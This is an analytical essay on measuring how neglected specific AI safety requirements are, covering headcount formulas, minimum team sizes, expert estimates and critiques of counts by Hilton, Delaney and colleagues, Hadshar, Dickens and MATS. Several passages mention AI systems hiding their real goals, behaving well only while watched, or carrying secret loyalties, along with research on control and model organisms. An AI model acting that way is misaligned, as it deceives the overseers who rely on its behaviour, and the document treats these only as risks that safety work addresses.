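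Critics have also pointed out that almost any subject has some part that nobody works on. Judged by the count alone, a single poor person who receives no aid would be a completely neglected cause. But defining a problem more narrowly also reduces its importance. In the earlier example of 60 people split among twelve requirements, an even split gives each requirement a twelfth of the people and a twelfth of the importance, so the importance per person doesn't change. For this reason, 80,000 Hours asks people to assess importance and neglectedness using the same definition of the problem. It is a mistake to combine a count for a narrow requirement with an argument about how dangerous AI is in general.

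### Work that needs a minimum team

The formula assumes that each person adds something and that the first adds the most, but some work is useless until a whole team is in place.

Suppose a company needs three people on duty at all times to stop attempts to steal its model weights. Someone who works about 34 hours a week covers a fifth of the week's 168 hours, so the company needs fifteen people. A smaller team leaves gaps that an attacker can wait for. Assume a full team does 150 units of good and a partial team does none. The table compares these values with the formula's, using k = 100.

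| People already there | Formula's value of one more person | Real gain from one more | Real gain from eleven more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 150 |
| 14 | 7 | 150 | 150 |
| 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The formula would send a lone applicant to the team of four, where they would achieve nothing, instead of the team of fourteen, which they would complete. A funder who can pay for eleven people should be happy to fund either team, but one who can pay for only five should not fund the team of four unless others will pay for the rest. For this reason, *A cause can be too neglected* suggests that the framework should account for how much one is prepared to invest.

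Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make the same objection to the way effective altruists assess charities. In their example, a farmer needs two people to lift a lump of hardened magma. One person alone lifts nothing, so an employer who judged the next worker by the last one's results would never hire anybody. They suggest looking at what whole teams could achieve. In principle, one can then credit each member with what they would add, averaged over every order in which the team could have formed, which economists call the Shapley value. Each of the fifteen guards has a Shapley value of 10 units. Côté and Steuwer concede that calculating it for aid charities would take far more information than anyone has.

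One reply is that people seldom know exactly how large a team is required. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, discusses donations to a political campaign, where the result is all or nothing but each donor can still expect to raise the chance of winning a little. Similarly, suppose that any team size from 5 to 24 is equally likely to be the minimum for the guards. Each person from the fifth to the twenty-fourth then has a 1 in 20 chance of completing the team, an expected gain of 7.5 units. This restores the case for joining a small team but not the assumption of diminishing returns, because each of these people adds the same expected value. Broi also objects to assuming that returns always diminish.

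80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because the first people to try something also find out whether it is worth doing. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area. But many AI safety requirements are about the size of one organisation's project, so the need for a minimum team size is a more serious objection to a count for one requirement than to a count for the field. Before using the formula, it is worth asking people who have run similar work how small a team they would start with.

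### Why so few people work on it

A low count is a reason to join only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. One good reason to stay away is that the problem may be too hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide but has only a few institutes trying to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think this would be very difficult. Someone who finds three people working on mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe should ask people who left the field why they did. A lack of funding would support joining, but four years of work on proofs that never covered a real system would support looking elsewhere.

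People may also be solving the problem already in the course of other work. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It counts only direct effort, and accounts for indirect work by giving such problems a lower solvability score, since a few more specialists will add little to a large effort already under way. Leaving indirect work out of the count without making this adjustment exaggerates the neglect.

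Companies may also meet a requirement because their customers demand it. Some people argue that this will happen with AI safety in general, since nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that tried to overpower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that a capable system might hide its real goals, so a company could sell a dangerous product believing it was safe. For each requirement, the argument therefore depends on whether customers would notice a failure before it did serious harm. They would quickly notice a chatbot that insulted them, so preventing insults probably doesn't need charitable money, but they wouldn't notice a model that behaved well only while someone was watching. Theft of model weights is an intermediate case, because the company loses valuable property but doesn't suffer all the harm the thieves do with it.

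The best kind of bad reason for neglect is that other people don't value the result. 80,000 Hours thinks that society greatly undervalues future generations, and cites an argument that if you care about something X times as much as the average person, you should expect working on it to have X times the impact by your own standards. A sceptic who gives future generations less weight could accept the count and still disagree that the work is neglected.

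### Skill, access and computing

A count of people doesn't show whether they are experts or beginners. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. If 100 people work on a requirement, and one of them is 50 times as productive as each of the others, losing that person reduces the count by 1% and the work by about a third (50 ÷ 149).

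Access is harder to put into a formula. For a requirement to test models before release, twenty academics who study how models hide their abilities might count for less than two of the developer's employees, because the academics may need an unreleased model that only the developer can access. The count should therefore record how many people have access to the systems that the requirement concerns.

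Computing can be combined with people in a simple way. Economists often multiply powers of two inputs, a form they call a Cobb-Douglas function, and the simplest version uses square roots:

effective effort = √(people × computing)

By this measure, 25 people with 16 units of computing (an effort of 20) achieve twice as much as 100 people with one unit (an effort of 10). An additional person also adds more when there is more computing. If a funder gives the 100 people four times as much computing, the next person adds twice as much as before. Using the lower of two scores would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the extra money would make the requirement look more crowded. That rule therefore suits a donor deciding where to send another dollar better than a researcher deciding where to work.

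### Asking experts how much is needed

All the rules so far need an estimate of how much work a requirement takes, and for new kinds of work only expert judgement can provide one. The survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority covers only the field as a whole, so it doesn't provide estimates for individual requirements.

A more useful question would be, "How many people would you need to have this working within two years, and what would each of them do?" If five experts separately answered 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60, the median would be 20, and a requirement with 4 people working on it would have far too few by every answer. If the count of 4 were wrong and it really had 22, three of the five experts would think it had enough. A better count would then be more useful than asking a sixth expert.

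Researchers stand to gain from saying that their subject needs more people, so the five experts should include some who would gain nothing from new money, such as an engineer who has done the equivalent job in another industry. The list of tasks also helps, because if an expert asks for 60 people but can describe work for only 12, the lower estimate is easier to check.

### Evidence of an owner and evidence of enough work

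Even an accurate count cannot show whether anyone is responsible for a requirement or whether the work on it is good enough. The table gives examples of evidence that could settle each question.

| Requirement | Evidence that someone is responsible | Evidence that the work is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Guard a company's model weights | A named executive who has the authority to delay a release over security | Outside specialists try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way, and fail |
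| Receive reports from AI company employees about serious risks | A law or official order that names the office, and an official who confirms it | Someone sends a test report by prior agreement, and the office acts on it in time |
| Detect hidden goals in a model before release | A written procedure that says who runs the check and who can stop the release | One team trains a model to have a secret goal, and another team finds it without help |

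A document and a phone call can show that a requirement has an owner, but to show that it has none, someone has to list everyone who might plausibly be responsible and get a "no" from each. A failure to reply doesn't count as a "no". If two organisations each say that the other is in charge, that is better evidence of a missing owner than any headcount.

The scope of the responsibility also matters. Every leading company might have an executive who is responsible for securing its own weights, while nobody is responsible for the security of the whole industry, including a small developer that has just trained a powerful model. Whoever writes the requirement should specify whether it concerns each company or the whole industry.

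The fact that a requirement has an owner is weak evidence that the work is good. A company could accept responsibility for its weights, employ 200 security staff and still lose the dummy file on the first attempt, while a team of five at another company kept it safe. Tests also have limits, since a team that finds one planted goal might miss one that arose by accident. But a failed test is strong evidence that a requirement isn't being met, even where the count is high, and a count of four is only a reason to run the test.

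## Requirements declared neglected, and what the counts contributed

The best-known claim that AI safety is neglected came from 80,000 Hours in 2022. In a profile of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, Benjamin Hilton called the search for solutions very neglected. He estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, two-thirds of them on technical research, and concluded that it might be the most pressing problem of all. He also estimated that about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, when billions were spent on making AI more capable.

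### Who the 300 were

Hilton was strict about whom he counted. He left out himself, although he had just written the profile, and everyone else at 80,000 Hours. As in his later estimate, he also left out trainees and people whose work on AI ethics or safety was unrelated to existential risk. He was unsure whether to count operations staff at safety organisations, but he thought such cases mattered much less than errors in his data, which came from the AI Watch database.

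A reader asked how the number could be so low when effective altruists had treated AI as a top priority for most of a decade. Hilton replied that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future. Three hundred people would be 15% to 30% of that smaller group. Hilton wrote 10%, and considered that a high proportion. He made this comparison because he expected nearly everyone in his count to belong to the movement. Its members had probably founded most of the organisations that started out working on AI safety.

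This rule comes close to counting people by their motives. Hilton's count would leave out a university researcher who made image classifiers harder to fool but had never thought about human extinction, even if advanced AI needed that kind of robustness. He chose the rule because he thought much ordinary safety work did little to prevent an existential catastrophe. In biology, by contrast, he thought much ordinary policy work also helped with the worst pandemics. Anyone who thinks ordinary AI safety work does help should expect a much larger count. Another reader thought 300 was surprisingly low even for effective altruists alone, having talked to so many who focused on AI.

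The exact headcount had little effect on the verdict. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a headcount of 300 scores 7.0 and $50 million scores 6.6. The lower of the two scores counts, so any headcount up to 500 would have given the same result. At 1,500 people, the top of Hilton's range, the score would have fallen by one point.

The profile didn't say how many people would be enough. In December 2022 Hilton raised the estimate to 400. The LessWrong post announcing the change, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, also gave a higher technical share, about three-quarters. A reader then asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. Someone answered that, judging by similar problems in the past, the minimum seemed to be a few thousand. Every estimate from 100 to 1,500 fell short of that standard, so a more accurate count would not have changed the verdict.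 The "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimated in 2026 would roughly meet it, but the organisation still argues that the field is small.

### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what kinds of safety research the leading AI companies were leaving to others. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the one area it fitted best. They then named three areas that might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in.

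| Area | Papers | Named as likely to progress slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No |
| Honest AI | 3 | No |
| Safety by design | 2 | Yes |
| Unlearning | 2 | No |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Yes |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes |
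| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | No |

Safety by design means building new kinds of AI that people have strong theoretical reasons to consider safe. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers build to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, much as biologists study mice. Multi-agent safety deals with what can go wrong when AI systems interact.

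If the number of papers alone had decided the three areas, control would be among them, because it had none, and unlearning would have been treated the same way as safety by design. But Delaney and colleagues also asked whether the companies were likely to have more reason to do the work in future, because it would improve their reputation, satisfy regulators or make their products more useful. The companies had such a reason to work on unlearning, since European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. They had reasons to avoid work on model organisms, because a company that shows its models can learn to deceive may alarm the public and invite regulation. Courts may also be more likely to find the company negligent if something goes wrong, because it knew of the danger.

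This is a better rule than a threshold because it takes into account why few people do the work and whether that will change. It is also harder to check because it depends on guesses about what companies will want.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety was misleading, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out. DeepMind already had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how several AI agents cooperate. The search missed these papers because some had a first author from outside DeepMind, some had no link on the company's website, and some had titles without the right keywords, such as "Melting Pot 2.0". Delaney and colleagues cite four such papers dated within the survey period. Counting all four would put multi-agent safety above honest AI and power-seeking, which have three papers each, although not all of the four are specifically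 about safety.

Small mistakes matter in a count of only 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues found that faulty code had excluded some papers from their first version, and they corrected it in September 2024. The corrected text still says that Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but the table has 19 in total, so they probably forgot to update that sentence.

Outside the companies, the British research agency ARIA was already putting £59 million into one branch of safety by design, AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues expected that branch to get plenty of attention whatever the companies did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had pulled back from another branch, which tries to define ideas like "agency" mathematically, because it doubted that results would come in time. So the two papers reflected both work going on elsewhere and a decision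 to pull back.

Delaney and colleagues warned against using their survey on its own to choose what to fund. The survey is now also out of date, and other counts show people working in areas where it found no papers. In 2025 McAleese listed 11 FTE in multi-agent alignment, and Arb Research estimated 5 to 50 FTE in AI control. The 2026 joint call for multi-agent research, worth up to $10 million, partly fits the forecast, because a public agency and charitable funders supplied much of the backing. But Google DeepMind also funded it, so at least one company was more interested than the paper count had suggested.

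### A few dozen people on power concentration

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) declared neglected the risk that AI could let a small group make all the important decisions about the future. She knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to prevent this, even fewer of them full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately.

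Many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society, such as antitrust lawyers and election monitors, work to keep power from becoming too concentrated. Hadshar left them out of her count because few of them focus on AI as the cause.

The rule also leaves out people whose work would reduce the risk but who do it for other reasons. Hadshar's suggestions include checking models for secret loyalties, which would make a model covertly serve one person or group, and tightening security inside AI companies. Both would also reduce other risks. The security engineers who guard model weights at Anthropic or OpenAI make it harder for anyone to tamper with a model, whether or not they have thought about coups. She also suggests designing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither gains too much influence. It is hard to think of many people who do that beyond the few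 dozen who work with this risk in mind. A single headcount for the whole risk doesn't show which requirements many people already work on and which perhaps nobody does.

Despite the low headcount, Hadshar thought most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because there were few jobs and careless work could backfire. Publicising ways to seize power, for example, might give someone ideas or start a scramble in which each side tries to grab power before the other can. But she thought people well placed to do the work should probably choose it over anything else. Someone judging by headcount alone would have directed far more people into the area.

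The number matters more in close comparisons, such as the one 80,000 Hours drew between power grabs and AI takeover when it updated its list in June 2025. On the logarithmic curve, the next person to work on power grabs would be worth three times as much with 30 people already working on them as with 90.

The phrase "we're aware of" suggests that the count came from what Hadshar and her colleagues knew. When she announced the profile, Hadshar acknowledged the limits of that knowledge. She had found surprisingly little on how AI might undermine people's ability to understand events and act together. She hoped she had missed existing work, but thought it more likely that there was little to find.

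A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on the announcement that people with plans in the area should apply for money to change careers, and hoped to see ten times as many people working on it by 2027. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* later listed a request for proposals on extreme power concentration, with a deadline of 2 July 2026. But in September 2026, 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* still put the number of people working on the problem at a few dozen. The funders could probably provide a better number, since they know how many people applied and how many they supported.

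### Dickens's lists of who is working on what

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens in 2025 to survey AI safety and find neglected projects. He narrowed the survey to two subjects, campaigning for policies against existential risk and making advanced AI go well for animals. For most ideas he tried to record who was already working on them, in a short entry headed "Who's working on it?" He had three months and no background in policy, and he says he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a PhD.

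Of the four, these lists come closest to showing who is responsible for what. He names seven groups that talk to policymakers about existential risk, but warns that this is fewer than it sounds, because some have at most one full-time person doing it. He names four projects that monitor whether AI companies meet safety standards, while McAleese's "watchdog" category has one person. He names three organisations that draft laws on existential risk, one of them mostly defunct by then.

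His lists were short because he included only groups that he knew had campaigned on existential risk specifically. That may be why the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation isn't among the seven. Policymakers who hear from its staff about AI regulation are still hearing from people who want AI to be safer, so whether he was right to omit it depends on how one states the requirement.

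Dickens's main claim is that advocacy is neglected compared with research. He didn't seriously try to estimate how much work goes into each, but cited two rough ratios. Jason Green-Lowe had estimated from LinkedIn that there were three governance researchers for every advocate. A ChatGPT count gave twice as many researchers as policy people, although Dickens noticed that it miscounted some things and covered only large organisations. Together these give 8 technical researchers and 3 policy researchers for each advocate, so advocates number about 9% of researchers. This may be the source of the claim, in the summary by Rethink Priorities, that spending on putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10% of spending on research.

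McAleese's lists have 79 FTE in advocacy, 161 in non-technical research and 223 in governance. That is 2 researchers per advocate if only non-technical research counts, and 4.9 if governance counts too, so Green-Lowe's ratio of 3 to 1 falls in between. If the 604 technical staff also count as researchers, there are 8% as many advocates as researchers. The estimates behind Dickens's claim were crude, but they seem to have been about right.

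Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that there are too few advocates. Dickens thinks there are too few mainly because he gives a 25% to 75% chance that AI will transform society within five years, which would leave little time for research to produce useful results. Someone who expects the transformation to take twenty years could accept the ratio and still fund research.

Dickens's argument about animals depends more on the number. He guesses that even an AI that shares human values has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. If returns are logarithmic, work on AI and animals is more cost-effective than AI safety work as long as it gets less than 20% of the resources AI safety gets. The summary lists its share as under 5%, which would make it at least four times as cost-effective, but includes no calculation. A 20% share would be about 220 FTE by McAleese's count of 1,100, and Dickens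 names only a few groups, so the share is probably well below that. The argument also assumes that the two problems matter equally and are equally easy to solve.

Dickens also considered the welfare of AI systems, some of which may have experiences that matter morally. He grouped it with several other problems that he called extremely important and more neglected than the risk of misaligned AI. He wrote that some enormous issues in this group had only one person in the world working on them, but he didn't say which, and he gave no headcount for AI welfare. He took the neglect for granted but left the whole group out of his priorities because he saw little chance of solving these problems before advanced AI arrives. He was unsure about this decision, and a headcount would have done little to resolve his doubt.

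### Which methods could have found an owner

The four sources differ in how they looked for people, and in how much their conclusions depended on what they found.

| Declaration | Source of the count | Could the method find an owner? | Did the count decide the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton, 300 people | A public database | It could find organisations, but not what they had agreed to do | No |
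| Delaney and colleagues, up to 2 papers in each of three areas | Company websites and a keyword search | Only an owner who publishes | No, expected incentives did |
| Hadshar, a few dozen people | What she and her colleagues knew | Only someone they already knew | Partly, in close comparisons |
| Dickens, few advocates | Rough ratios, and lists of groups | Yes, where he asked people doing the work | No, his view of timing did |
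| Dickens, under 5% for animals | No calculation given | The lists could, but the percentage could not | Yes |

The best evidence that no one is working on a task comes from a personal message. One of Dickens's ideas was a voluntary agreement among leading AI scientists not to build advanced AI, which the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested. Ord, the most obvious person to take it on, told Dickens that he had looked into whether it could work but wasn't actively pursuing it. Someone who had helped write AI legislation also told Dickens that few people were doing so. Dickens still allowed that there might be others, since draft laws often stay private.

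Most of his other empty entries are weaker. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody was systematically talking to AI company executives about safety, but such conversations rarely leave a public trace, so a search of websites would miss them. He also wrote that nobody he knew of was approaching international peace organisations about AI. A few emails to those organisations could test that, because they would know who had contacted them.

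A long list of organisations can be misleading too. For writing safety standards, Dickens names a small group called AI Standards Lab, as well as AI companies and government bodies, which looks like plenty of people. But a reader who sits on an OECD working group on AI said that large companies employ people whose job is to attend standards bodies and make sure the results suit the company. The academics and campaigners who might balance them fit the meetings in around teaching, management and fundraising, and the reader kept seeing the same exhausted people. If the requirement is for someone to represent the public interest at every important meeting, company staff don't satisfy it, and the same few people may be counted for every committee.

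Only Hilton clearly made a new count, later in 2022. Delaney and colleagues corrected an error in theirs and listed the multi-agent work they had missed. Both did their own checking, without asking the organisations they had counted whether the numbers were right.

### Applicants and money without senior staff

Declaring an area neglected is usually meant to bring in people and money, but these may not be what it lacks. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organisations with money still couldn't take on many of the applicants. They chose people who could work alone from the start and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

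According to a review of published posts on hiring, compiled in April 2026, many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, but the compiler expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, about twice McAleese's count for the entire field. Adverts for general staff seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom suited the employer. The review draws heavily on MATS, so it isn't independent confirmation of the interviews, and its compiler had been in the field for only four months.

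A rough calculation shows why so many graduates can't all find places. If one in five of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count is senior enough to supervise, and each can take five juniors, they would have room for about 600 people. That is roughly a quarter of one year's fellows, and many of those places would already be full.

Suppose a requirement has two senior researchers, each supervising four juniors, the most they have time for. A funder who sees ten people and pays for another junior will raise the count to eleven and get little more work. A third senior researcher would make room for four more juniors, so the team could grow to fifteen. The formula for diminishing returns treats the two hires as identical.

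In 2022, Hilton gave a lack of mentors as one reason his count was so low. The field has nearly tripled since then by McAleese's counts, and employers still report a shortage of mentors. The shortage may get worse, because the people MATS interviewed expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior researchers within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice bad design in AI-written code that beginners often accept.

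Some gaps have other causes. A few large organisations had enough senior staff to grow but couldn't get permission for more posts. AI companies mostly hire from their own engineering teams to build safety measures into their products, because the work requires knowing the company's systems. An outside training programme would do little for a requirement that depends on those engineers. The reader who described the standards meetings also said that the EU AI Office was still struggling to find staff despite having a budget and legal responsibilities.

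Anyone who contacts organisations to check a headcount can find out which of these problems each one has by asking, "If you had money for five more people tomorrow, who would supervise them?"
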